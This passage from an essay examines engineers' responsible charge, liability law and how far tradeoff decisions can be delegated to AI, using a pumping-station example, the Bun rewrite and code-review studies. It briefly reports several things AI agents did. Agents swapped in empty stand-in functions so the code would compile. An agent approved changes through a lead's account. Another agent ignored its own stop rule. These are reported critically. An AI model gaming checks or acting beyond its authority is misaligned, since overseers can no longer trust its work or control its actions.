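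Under NSPE's definition, the engineer must make engineering decisions personally or through others under her direction and control. Dropping 397 designs is a series of engineering decisions. If an AI tool can't be one of those "others", the decisions must be her own, and the sensible way to ensure that is to set the rules the tool applies. She might limit the search to land the council owns, cap the yearly chance of a flood at 1.0%, and ask for every undominated design on cost, flood risk and build time. When the tool drops a design for exceeding the cap, it applies her decision. She would still need to look at some of the rejected designs, especially those just over the cap. If the rules turned out badly, she would need to change them and run the search again.

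This fits the North Carolina rule, which requires the engineer to have authority to change, reject or approve both the work in progress and the final product. She must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. An engineer who first sees the work as three finished designs would struggle to meet either requirement.

Responsible charge doesn't give the engineer the right to set the council's priorities. If the tool combines cost and flood risk into a single score and reports only the top-scoring design, it uses a weighting that neither she nor the council chose. Her seal on that design wouldn't fix this. She should show the council the undominated designs (those where no alternative lowers cost or flood risk without raising the other), with figures she can defend.

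Regulators have not settled how well engineers must understand the AI tools they use. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors expects engineers to be able to reproduce a tool's output without any AI program. That is reasonable for a failure rate, but nobody could repeat a search through billions of combinations by hand. The robot-design study by Wilhelm and colleagues suggests a way around this problem. The AI could write equations for an engineer to correct, and a conventional solver could do the search, which the engineer could then rerun without the AI.

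Guidance from British Columbia's engineering regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, is stricter in one respect. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) advises engineers not to rely on AI outputs for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind them. Read literally, that would rule out most language models for safety work, since even their makers can explain only part of how they reach an answer. Legal 500 is less strict, saying that an architect needn't understand every internal operation of a tool but must be able to test its output, recognise its limits and withhold approval.

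The looser view works well for predictions, because an engineer can check a failure rate using another method. It works less well for the choice between A, B and C, because no test will show that a tool weighed cost against flooding correctly. For that choice, she needs to see the reasoning, or at least the weights.

### Which rules bind

Nearly all professional bodies agree that professionals remain responsible when they use AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement. Under this policy, engineers can't blame the tool, but the policy doesn't specify how closely they must direct it.

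American architects call their counterpart to responsible charge "responsible control." The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) defines it as having ultimate authority over the design and technical decisions, and the knowledge and ability to "oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. Delegating a comparison of options to a tool fits this wording more easily than it fits NSPE's. NCARB's 2024 statement on AI (in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*) followed a workshop where 150 members of licensing boards disagreed about how regulators should engage with AI. But they came close to consensus that regulators shouldn't restrict helpful technology and that any new rule must keep the architect in responsible control. NCARB planned to reassess whether its definition of responsible control suits AI tools.

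The Interorganizational Council on Regulation (ICOR) joins NCARB with the regulators' organisations for interior design, landscape architecture, and engineering and surveying. CLARB's *Highlights from the January 2026 ICOR Leadership Meeting* (2026) reports that ICOR's leaders approved a joint statement that AI can support practice but not replace professional judgement, ethical responsibility or regulatory accountability. NCEES, the engineering and surveying member, says in its own position statement that it expects licensees to check AI results independently and document the methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors shared the NCEES statement with licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

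In Canada, British Columbia's advisory on AI gets its authority from existing bylaws. Engineers there must complete a documented risk assessment for all professional work, and a separate professional must independently review any high-risk work. An engineer who uses AI to help make a design decision must document that use as fully as she would her own calculations, and keep the records for at least ten years. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) states that engineers' existing duties continue when they use AI. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports responsible and transparent use of AI.

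*Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for the federation Engineers Europe, states that signing off work is a personal responsibility that engineers cannot delegate to tools. The checks it recommends depend on the risk. Tidying up text needs only a basic review, but any use that influences a design decision is high-risk and needs formal verification, traceable assumptions and independent review. Using a tool to compare the town's pumping stations would count as high-risk.

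The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further than most professional bodies. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), took effect on 9 March 2026, and members and regulated firms must comply with it (Ward, 2026, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*). The standard covers surveyors, not engineers, but a surveyor might well supply the town's cost figures.

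| Document | What force it has |
|---|---|
| Case 24-2 from NSPE | An advisory ethics opinion |
| Policy statement from ASCE | Advice |
| Statements from NCARB and ICOR | Advice; state licensing laws bind architects |
| NCEES statement, as sent out by the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors | Advice, unless a state adopts it |
| AI guidelines from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Guidance; the state's rule on seals binds |
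| Advisory from Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Guidance, which Ontario also uses; British Columbia's bylaws bind there |
| Advice note by Cortis and colleagues | Advice; national laws bind |
| Standard from RICS | Binds members and regulated firms worldwide |

Advice can still matter in court, because an expert witness may cite it as evidence of good practice. The American Council of Engineering Companies evidently had this in mind when it stressed that its own AI guidelines don't establish any part of the standard of care.

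### A reasonable choice can still flood a street

The standard of care comes from the law of negligence. Someone who sues an engineer for negligence generally has to show that the engineer owed them a duty of care, that her work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent engineer in the same circumstances, and that this caused their loss. The standard is the same whether or not she used a language model.

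An AI error isn't negligence in itself. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) drew on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, clients, regulators, lawyers and insurers. The legal and insurance participants said that liability arises when an engineer relies on a wrong output without reasonable checking. Legal 500 gives an example from architecture, in which a language model cites a fire-safety provision that isn't in the local edition of the building code. An architect seals the result without anyone looking up the provision, which couldn't be defended as a tradeoff.

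A choice between undominated options is different. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that people owe a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. On the street of shops and houses, a flood does £12 million of damage. B costs £1 million more than A and prevents another £2.16 million of expected damage over 30 years, so building A would look careless. C costs £2 million more than B but prevents only another £1.08 million, so a reasonable engineer could choose B.

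B still has about an 11% chance of flooding the street at least once in 30 years. If it does, the shopkeepers will suffer harm from a choice that wasn't negligent. Any compensation would have to come from something other than a negligence claim, such as insurance or a promise by the council.

Courts also leave room for professional disagreement. One competent engineer might estimate the damage from a flood at £5 million, which favours design A, and another at £7 million, which favours design B. In England, since the 1957 case *Bolam*, a professional has not normally been negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have accepted what she did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that their opinion must withstand logical analysis. If both estimates meet that standard, choosing either design should not count as negligence.

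An undominated option can still be negligent. Building A beside a hospital would probably fall below the standard of care, even though A is the cheapest option. An engineer might also be negligent if she recommended B without mentioning C. English and Scottish courts have developed this point furthest for doctors. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell a patient about material risks and reasonable alternatives, because weighing them is up to the patient. How far that reasoning extends to engineers is less certain, but it suits contested decisions well.

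Liability also depends on whether the engineer's carelessness caused the harm. If she accepted the tool's recommendation of B without reading the comparison, but a proper comparison would also have favoured B, the residents would struggle to show that her carelessness caused the flood. Her licensing board could still discipline her, because responsible charge doesn't depend on anybody being harmed.

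Technology may also raise the standard of care. The ACEC Research Institute expects that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use an AI review that would have caught an error.

### What Europe and California have changed

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The European Union's new rules, Directive 2024/2853, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

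The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Movable items count as products even after a builder fixes them into a building, so the directive covers the town's pumps and their control software but not the station's concrete walls.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, which leaves room for tradeoffs. For example, a maker can sell a cheaper pump alongside a more reliable one. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

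Manufacturers keep a "development-risk" defence, which lets them escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product reached the market or while it was still under their control. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that the company itself didn't know. Individual countries may exclude the defence under certain conditions. An AI company's argument that no one could have predicted a particular wrong answer is weak if researchers had already documented the same type of mistake, and it gets weaker when the company keeps updating the model.

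A companion proposal, the European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims against engineers and their firms therefore still depend on each country's own law.

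The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Makers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, disregarding an output and stopping the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet binding as of December 2026, because a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

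They may never cover the tool that compared the town's designs, because the listed uses include safety components in the operation of water supplies but not design software for drainage. The Act's oversight requirement is also less demanding than responsible charge. An operator who can understand and override a system may meet it without having shaped the work from the start.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused it autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would probably fail there too. Defendants aren't automatically liable, though, and may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

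### One wrong failure rate

An invented failure shows how these rules fit together. The firm's AI tool calculates B's yearly chance of flooding from the chance that both of its pumps fail. Either pump alone can keep the street dry, and each has a 6.3% chance of failing in the year's worst storm. The tool multiplies the two figures and gets 0.4%. But both pumps get their power, including backup power from the generator, through a single switchboard. The switchboard has a 1.0% chance of failing in the same storm, so the true figure is about 1.4%.

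A floods in 1.0% of years, costs £1 million less and takes four months less to build, so it is in fact better than B on all three measures. The council buys B, the worse station, because it thinks it is paying for safety. In the third winter the switchboard fails, and the flood does £12 million of damage.

Checking for shared causes of failure is a routine part of reliability engineering, so the engineer who sealed the design was probably negligent. If she saw only the finished drawings, she was also never in responsible charge. Participants in the ACEC Research Institute's study thought firms should record which assumptions they accepted or rejected and how they reached the final decision, though they didn't generally favour logging every exchange with an AI. Without such a record, she would have to rely on memory to show that she made the check, but the gap wouldn't prove that she didn't.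 If the firm gave her more designs than anyone could direct properly, it should share the blame instead of using her as a moral crumple zone.

The flood victims and the council are more likely to pursue the firm, which normally answers for its employees' negligence and has more money. The firm's obligations to the council depend on their contract. Engineers usually promise reasonable skill and care, but if this firm had guaranteed a yearly flood chance of no more than 0.4%, it would have broken the contract even if it had been careful. Contracts also commonly cap liability. If the cap were £5 million and the council had promised to cover all £12 million of flood losses, the council could recover at most £5 million from the firm. The cap wouldn't bind residents who never signed the contract, although national law would determine whether they could sue the firm directly.

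The council made a reasonable choice given the figures it had, and its engineers' mistake doesn't make that choice negligent. It still has to explain the decision to residents. It could also share the fault if, for instance, it had refused to pay for an independent review that the firm recommended.

A couple of participants in the ACEC Research Institute's study said some public clients now include contract terms on AI, covering acceptable uses, confidentiality, disclosure and approval. Most public clients in the study were more relaxed, and one said, "I care whether the answer is right." That standard suits the failure rate, which has a right answer, but for the choice between B and C, the client should also care whose weights the tool used.

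The tool's maker will probably rely on its terms of use, since software licences often disclaim accuracy and limit liability to the fees paid. If the firm paid £20,000 a year for the tool, it might recover no more than that. In an EU country, such terms wouldn't stop residents from claiming under the new directive if the tool reached the market after 9 December 2026. Residents could claim for a ruined family house but not for a shop's stock, because the directive excludes property used only for business.

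The maker could answer the family's claim by arguing that the 0.4% was only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The family would reply that the software that produced the figure was defective. Courts have yet to decide between these arguments. The development-risk defence probably wouldn't help the maker, since engineers have known about shared failures for decades. If the maker were liable, the engineer's carelessness wouldn't reduce the damages owed to the family, though the maker might try to recover some of the money from her firm.

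Whether the firm can pay may depend on its insurer. Professional liability insurance generally covers negligence up to a limit, but often excludes promises that go beyond reasonable care. A guarantee of 0.4% could therefore leave a careful firm liable and uninsured. The policy that applies is usually the one in force when somebody makes a claim, not when the engineer did the work. If the firm accepted an AI exclusion two years after sealing the design, it could lose cover for the station as well as for new projects.

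The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted such an exclusion in 2025, an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. A broad exclusion could cause a dispute even if AI had written only part of a report. Legal 500 notes that insurers are examining how design firms use AI and may ask for evidence of their checks, and it recommends that firms look for exclusions with their brokers. Mandatory professional standards give insurers specific requirements to ask about, and CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) links the RICS standard to surveyors' insurance. If the insurer refuses to pay and the firm goes bankrupt, the council may recover very little of the £5 million it is owed.

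### Software without a seal

Most software developers hold no licence. NCEES offered an American licensing exam in software engineering from 2013 but dropped it after April 2019, when only 81 people had taken it. Physical engineers don't all need a licence either. Many American states exempt those who work for manufacturers, so the designers of cars and washing machines often have no licence that could be revoked.

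NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The proposal could apply to whoever built the tool that miscalculated B's failure rate. It is a lobbying position, and no general law yet requires it.

Open-source projects have written their own rules. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers, requires contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change. Its guidance on AI assistants forbids AI agents from adding that line. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility for the contribution. An "Assisted-by" line should name the AI tool. Gentoo, a version of Linux, has instead banned AI-generated contributions since 2024.

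By signing off on code, a contributor declares that she has the right to submit it under the project's licence. Unlike an engineer's seal, the sign-off doesn't certify that she is competent or that the code is safe. Maintainers can ask her why she favoured speed over memory use and refuse the change if they dislike the answer, but no state board can stop her from programming. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programs, also expects contributors to be able to answer questions about AI-assisted work.

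The kernel's rule is also easier to satisfy than responsible charge. A contributor can satisfy it by letting an agent choose the design, reading the result closely and signing. Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who let an agent choose the design and then only reviewed the plans, however closely, would have no right to seal them.

Taking "full responsibility" within a project also doesn't usually mean paying for damage such as flooding. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, and the EU directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds the kernel into a pump controller is not exempt, and is liable if a defect in the kernel's code makes the controller unsafe.

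Many smaller programs have neither a seal nor a sign-off. When the potter's website sells the same vase twice because of a choice she never knew the agent had made, she owes the disappointed customer a refund, since the customer's contract is with her. The EU directive wouldn't help her, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses, and the agent's terms of use probably rule out a claim against its maker.

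## Which tradeoff decisions to delegate to AI, and on what terms

The potter gave her agent more of the decision than she realised. She could have asked it for a list of ways to handle the last vase, told it to stop and ask before picking one, or given it a rule and let it work. An owner can delegate a decision to an AI system in at least five degrees:

| What the AI system does | Thinks of options | Predicts consequences | Sets priorities | Chooses | Answers for it |
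|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists options | AI and people | AI; people check | People | People | People |
| Recommends one | AI | AI; people check | People, or the AI if they state none | People | People |
| Acts after approval | AI | AI; people may check | People, or the AI if they state none | AI proposes; a person approves or refuses | People |
| Acts within stated limits | AI | AI | People, as far as the limits go | AI | People |
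| Acts freely | AI | AI | AI | AI | People |

The last column is the same in every row because somebody has to answer for the choice even when the AI made it. That person may know much less about a choice in the bottom row than about one in the top row.

The rows run from least to most freedom to act, but an AI system with little freedom can still decide most of a tradeoff. If a council asks for a recommendation without stating a weight, and then accepts it, the AI has set the priorities. A council that states its rate first still sets the priorities, even if it lets an agent order the pumps.

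Software developers have quickly given AI a larger role in these decisions. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) studied four prominent early users of coding agents. In 2025, all four made architecture and technology decisions themselves, though agents could draft documents and suggest alternatives. A 2026 survey in the same study found that agents were much more involved, but people were still accountable. Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

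### Criticality

How far down the table to go depends partly on how much damage a mistake would do. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at EuroPLoP, a software design conference held in Germany in July 2026. One participant described a decision's criticality as how uncertain it is combined with how hard it would be to change later, and nobody objected. The group would accept an AI proposal they didn't fully understand if they could limit the damage; otherwise they would check it thoroughly.

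The participants broadly agreed that people should keep deciding on the architecture, answering for the result, and writing the rules that agents work under. One participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". Others doubted that a single person could answer for a huge system managed by AI. They thought either the AI's maker should pay for damage or the system's owner should employ enough people to oversee it properly.

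They also worried about "cognitive debt", the understanding people lose when they accept an AI's decisions without working through them. Van Heesch and colleagues add that an agent that keeps asking for confirmation encourages "fly-by approval", where people consent as automatically as they dismiss cookie banners. One participant worried more narrowly that an architect who lets an AI find a workable design may never learn what other designs were possible.

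The sample is small and unusual. The 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire had a median of five years' experience in software architecture. Twelve were academics, and five used AI only occasionally. All the participants attended the same conference, where people care about architecture more than most programmers do. People who make architectural decisions for a living also have a reason to think people should keep making them. The discussion shows what some practitioners want, but not whether they choose better than agents do. Their test is more useful than their consensus because anyone can try it on a real decision.

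A rough way to apply it is to multiply the chance that the owner will want to change a decision by the cost of changing it. With invented figures:

| Decision | Chance of wanting to change it | Cost of changing it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging library | 30% | £1,000 | £300 |
| Database schema holding live customer data | 20% | £150,000 | £30,000 |
| Pumping-station layout, once built | 5% | £2 million | £100,000 |

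The product is the most money that perfect checking could save by avoiding later changes. A £500 review of the logging library would therefore lose money even if it caught every mistake, while several weeks of an engineer's time on the station's layout could easily save more than they cost.

A logging library records what a program does so that programmers can trace faults. If the rest of the program calls it through one file, an agent can replace it in an afternoon. The owner can therefore let the agent choose the library within limits, such as a list of acceptable licences and a ban on writing customers' details to the log.

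A schema defines what facts a database holds and how they connect. Suppose the potter's shop stores only each customer's latest address. While the database is empty, a programmer can change that in minutes. Once it holds 200,000 customers, she has to move the data while people are still placing orders, and she can't recover the old addresses that the program overwrote. An agent could add a column within stated limits, but before deleting or rearranging data, it should test the change on a copy and wait for approval.

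The station's layout fixes where the pumps, pipes and switchboard go. Moving the switchboard on a drawing takes an hour, but moving it after the builders have poured the concrete might mean rebuilding a wall. Here the AI should list options and predict their effects, within rules set by the engineer in responsible charge, and the council should choose between cost and flood risk. But an agent can place the lights by itself if it follows the electrical code.

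### Where criticality misleads

A decision that is easy to change can still do lasting harm before anyone changes it. In December 2021, programmers learned that a flaw in Log4j, a popular logging library, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Many owners could install a corrected version quickly, but that didn't undo break-ins that had already happened. Similarly, the company running the pumping station could have moved the generator's service back to spring with one phone call, but after the flood it was too late. The estimate of how hard a decision is to change should therefore include any irreversible damage it could do first.

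The test can also fail because it covers only one decision at a time. Suppose an agent adds 300 calls to one company's cloud services over a year, and a programmer could replace any one of them in two hours. Each choice looks trivial, but replacing all of them would take 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. By then the potter would depend on that company, though nobody had decided that she should. The risk is realistic because Catal and colleagues found that an agent's early choice of provider tended to carry over into later files.

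Limits on individual changes don't prevent this. If an agent may delay any maintenance job that adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a flood, forty such delays could nearly double B's chance, from 0.4% to almost 0.8%. The owner also has to cap the total, or have someone review the accumulated result every few months and ask whether the owner would have chosen it all at once.

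A choice can be easy to reverse and still be contested. Suppose the operating company can test its pumps at six in the morning, which wakes the neighbours, or at noon, which means paying a second crew. The company can switch times the next day, so the decision scores low on criticality, but the neighbours and the company rank sleep and money differently. Criticality helps determine how much checking a choice needs, but not whose priorities the agent should follow.

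### The Bun port

AI can make a decision less critical by making it easier to undo. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He writes that until very recently the choice of language was a "one-way decision" for such a project.

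Sumner decided to move Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because programmers had to remember to release memory by hand, and he wanted a language that would catch many of those mistakes automatically. He considered staying with Zig under strict style rules, but thought they would be awkward to use and would guarantee less than Rust. He also considered C++, but it would still have depended on reviewers to enforce the rules. He then decided to convert everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the old structure so that his team would recognise the code.

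About 64 copies of Claude then worked at a time. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changed code without the writer's reasoning and caught serious faults in code that looked plausible. Sumner watched the results and changed the instructions when the copies made mistakes. For example, they had replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins when told to get the code to compile. He merged the new code into the main project once the full test suite passed, but held back the release because he wasn't yet confident in it.

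Direction and execution were not completely separate. Bun's account lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit. Sumner had asked for the same behaviour as before, so this was an error, not a tradeoff, but it shows that a consequential number can get past AI reviewers and more than a million automated checks.

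Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so an independent estimate would be more persuasive. Willison (2026) found the new version's number in his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code, which is at least some outside evidence that the result is in use. He also quotes a comment by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concludes that languages are less and less a form of lock-in and that even Rust is now "expendable".

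That is plausible for projects like Bun, whose tests don't depend on the language it is written in. Without good tests, developers couldn't tell whether a port had worked. Making code easier to rewrite also doesn't recover addresses that a database has overwritten or move a station's concrete, so decisions about the schema and the station layout remain nearly as critical as before.

### The case against human code review

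Most software teams have a person read each change before it joins the main program. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that this is no longer necessary. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist in Stockholm, makes three claims:

- Agents can serve every purpose of code review (finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team informed) faster and more cheaply than people.
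- Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. People can't see subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve without real scrutiny, and they can't keep up with the volume.
- Review now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and the defects that only a person would catch are becoming rarer.

He proposes that a second, independent agent check each change, and that people be called in when an agent is unsure or a change is risky. He presents no new experiment. The claim about knowledge is the weakest, because an agent can write an explanation of every change without anybody on the team reading it.

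Monperrus also answers the objection that only people can judge whether a change suits a system's long-term design. He says that reviewers mostly comment on surface defects and style, and that design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews are better places to settle architecture. He is right about decisions that somebody recognises in advance. But agents also make architectural choices while writing code, as when Claude Code added a database to a chatbot although the request hadn't mentioned one. If nobody wrote a design document for the database, it won't come up in an architecture review, so somebody or something still has to notice that the change contains a decision.

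He responds similarly to the ethical objection that a change might invade users' privacy or treat a group unfairly. He says that agents already flag some such problems, and that people should deal with ethics when they set requirements and when they monitor the finished product. Setting requirements early is good advice, but it covers only the problems people thought of. Monitoring finds harm after it has started, which may be acceptable when search results are badly ranked, but at the pumping station it would have detected nothing before the flood.

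Sending people the changes an agent is unsure about doesn't fill this gap either. The agent may be sure that its code for selling the last vase works, because both designs work. It should be unsure about what the potter wants, but it can only report that uncertainty if it looks for it.

Monperrus would keep human approval for new architecture, high-risk changes, code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. Contested tradeoffs with unstated priorities belong in that last group, so he is less opposed to human decisions than his paper's title suggests. His argument is strongest against making people read every line of routine code, which uses up attention they could spend on contested tradeoffs.

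### When approval becomes a formality

One company's records show what happens to review when agents speed up the writing. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed within a year, using AI. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 proposed changes to 44.3. (He and colleagues can't attribute all of that to AI. Their main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.)

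| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment. Among changes that a person reviewed, the share with no written comment rose from roughly 56% to 69%.

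The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which gives Monperrus some support. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses outages and hard-to-maintain code. It also shows very little about tradeoffs, because developers undo changes that break something, and neither way of selling the last vase breaks anything.

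Changes labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as similar changes by the same developer, and they drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points in review rates between AI-written and other changes across 224 organisations, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The shortage of reviewers' attention seems to affect all code, not only code written by AI.

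*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who typically spent about three hours a week on code review. In five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. A developer who reviews 20 changes in three hours has nine minutes for each. If she had to review 40 in the same time, she would have four and a half. AI reviewers may not help, since *Level Up!* found that developers who used them had no less difficulty keeping up.

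Approval is a formality if the approver would have approved any proposal. One way to check for this is to occasionally slip in a proposal that breaks a stated priority and see whether anyone refuses it, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. Another is to ask the approver a day later what the main alternative was. If she can't name it, she probably didn't make the decision, even though she approved the code. Both checks are better than looking at the approval rate, which may be high because most proposals are good.

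Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined the documentation and terms of several coding tools. They point out that an approval records that somebody with authority clicked a button, not what that person understood. This was true before AI, but now the approver may not be a person. The terms for Cursor, a coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes an agent that can evaluate them and record an approval. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a financial start-up where 71 of 263 changes went into the main program solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, which would have made those changes hard for him to defend.

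### What a named person needs

A person can fairly be held accountable for a delegated choice only if the priorities were set before the agent started. Otherwise, they can only defend whatever the agent did, as the company whose agent postponed the generator's service had to do. Tools such as Aporia can help by generating questions about choices the owner hasn't thought of.

Something other than the agent also needs to enforce the limits. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects. After each block of work, an agent had to compare the files with a list of permitted changes and stop if it found any others. It recorded unlisted changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases. Most of the changes came from the researchers' own requests or from other software on the computer, so little harm followed. But the agent was still deciding when its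 own rule applied, which it couldn't do if a permission system blocked it from moving the generator's service.

She also needs the rejected options and the reason for dropping each. Without them, she can confirm that B is an adequate station but can't explain why the council isn't building C.

Then she needs the authority and the time to refuse, which the night technician, with 90 seconds for each change, didn't have. If a proper decision takes 20 minutes and she has four hours a day for them, she can make 12, and any others have to wait or go to somebody else.

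All this belongs in a decision record. Software architects have long written short ones, and Abdo and Brom's version adds an observable trigger for reopening the decision. One for the pumping station, with invented names, might look like this:

| Pumping station, decision 1 | |
|---|---|
| Decision | Build B: £5.0 million, 0.4% yearly chance of a flood, 12 months |
| Decided by | The town council. Joan Hartley, who chairs the works committee, answers for it |
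| Priorities, agreed before the search | Pay up to £300,000 for each tenth of a point off the yearly chance of a flood |
| Rejected | A: saves £1.0 million but floods more often than that rate justifies. C: its extra safety costs £667,000 per tenth. D: worse than B on cost, risk and time |
| What the AI did | Generated 400 designs and applied the engineer's rules. The full list is on file |
| Weakest assumption | The 0.4% treats the two pumps as failing independently. Tom Reeve, the engineer, will check this before the council signs the contract |
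| Reopen before signing if | B's price passes £5.8 million, or its yearly chance of a flood passes 0.6% |
| Reopen after opening if | Both pumps stop at once, or a new building would raise the damage from a flood above £22 million |

The triggers for reopening the decision come from the priorities. B's chance of a flood is 0.6 percentage points lower than A's. At £300,000 per tenth of a point, that difference is worth £1.8 million, so B stops being the better buy if its price passes £5.8 million. At its present price, B has to beat A by at least 0.33 points, so its chance of a flood must stay below about 0.67%. The record uses 0.6% to leave a margin. Once the station is built, the council can't exchange it for A, so reopening the decision would mean considering additions such as a second switchboard.

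An agent can draft much of the decision record, and several people in the EuroPLoP discussion already use AI this way. The reasons should come from whoever made the choice, because an agent can give a convincing reason for choosing any of the four stations. Participants found that agents read old records at the start of new work, so a priority the council writes down can guide the next agent too.

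The row for the weakest assumption may be the most valuable. In the hypothetical failure described earlier, a shared switchboard raised B's true chance of a flood to about 1.4%. If Reeve discovers the shared switchboard before the council signs, Hartley has to bring the decision back because 1.4% is far above the trigger.
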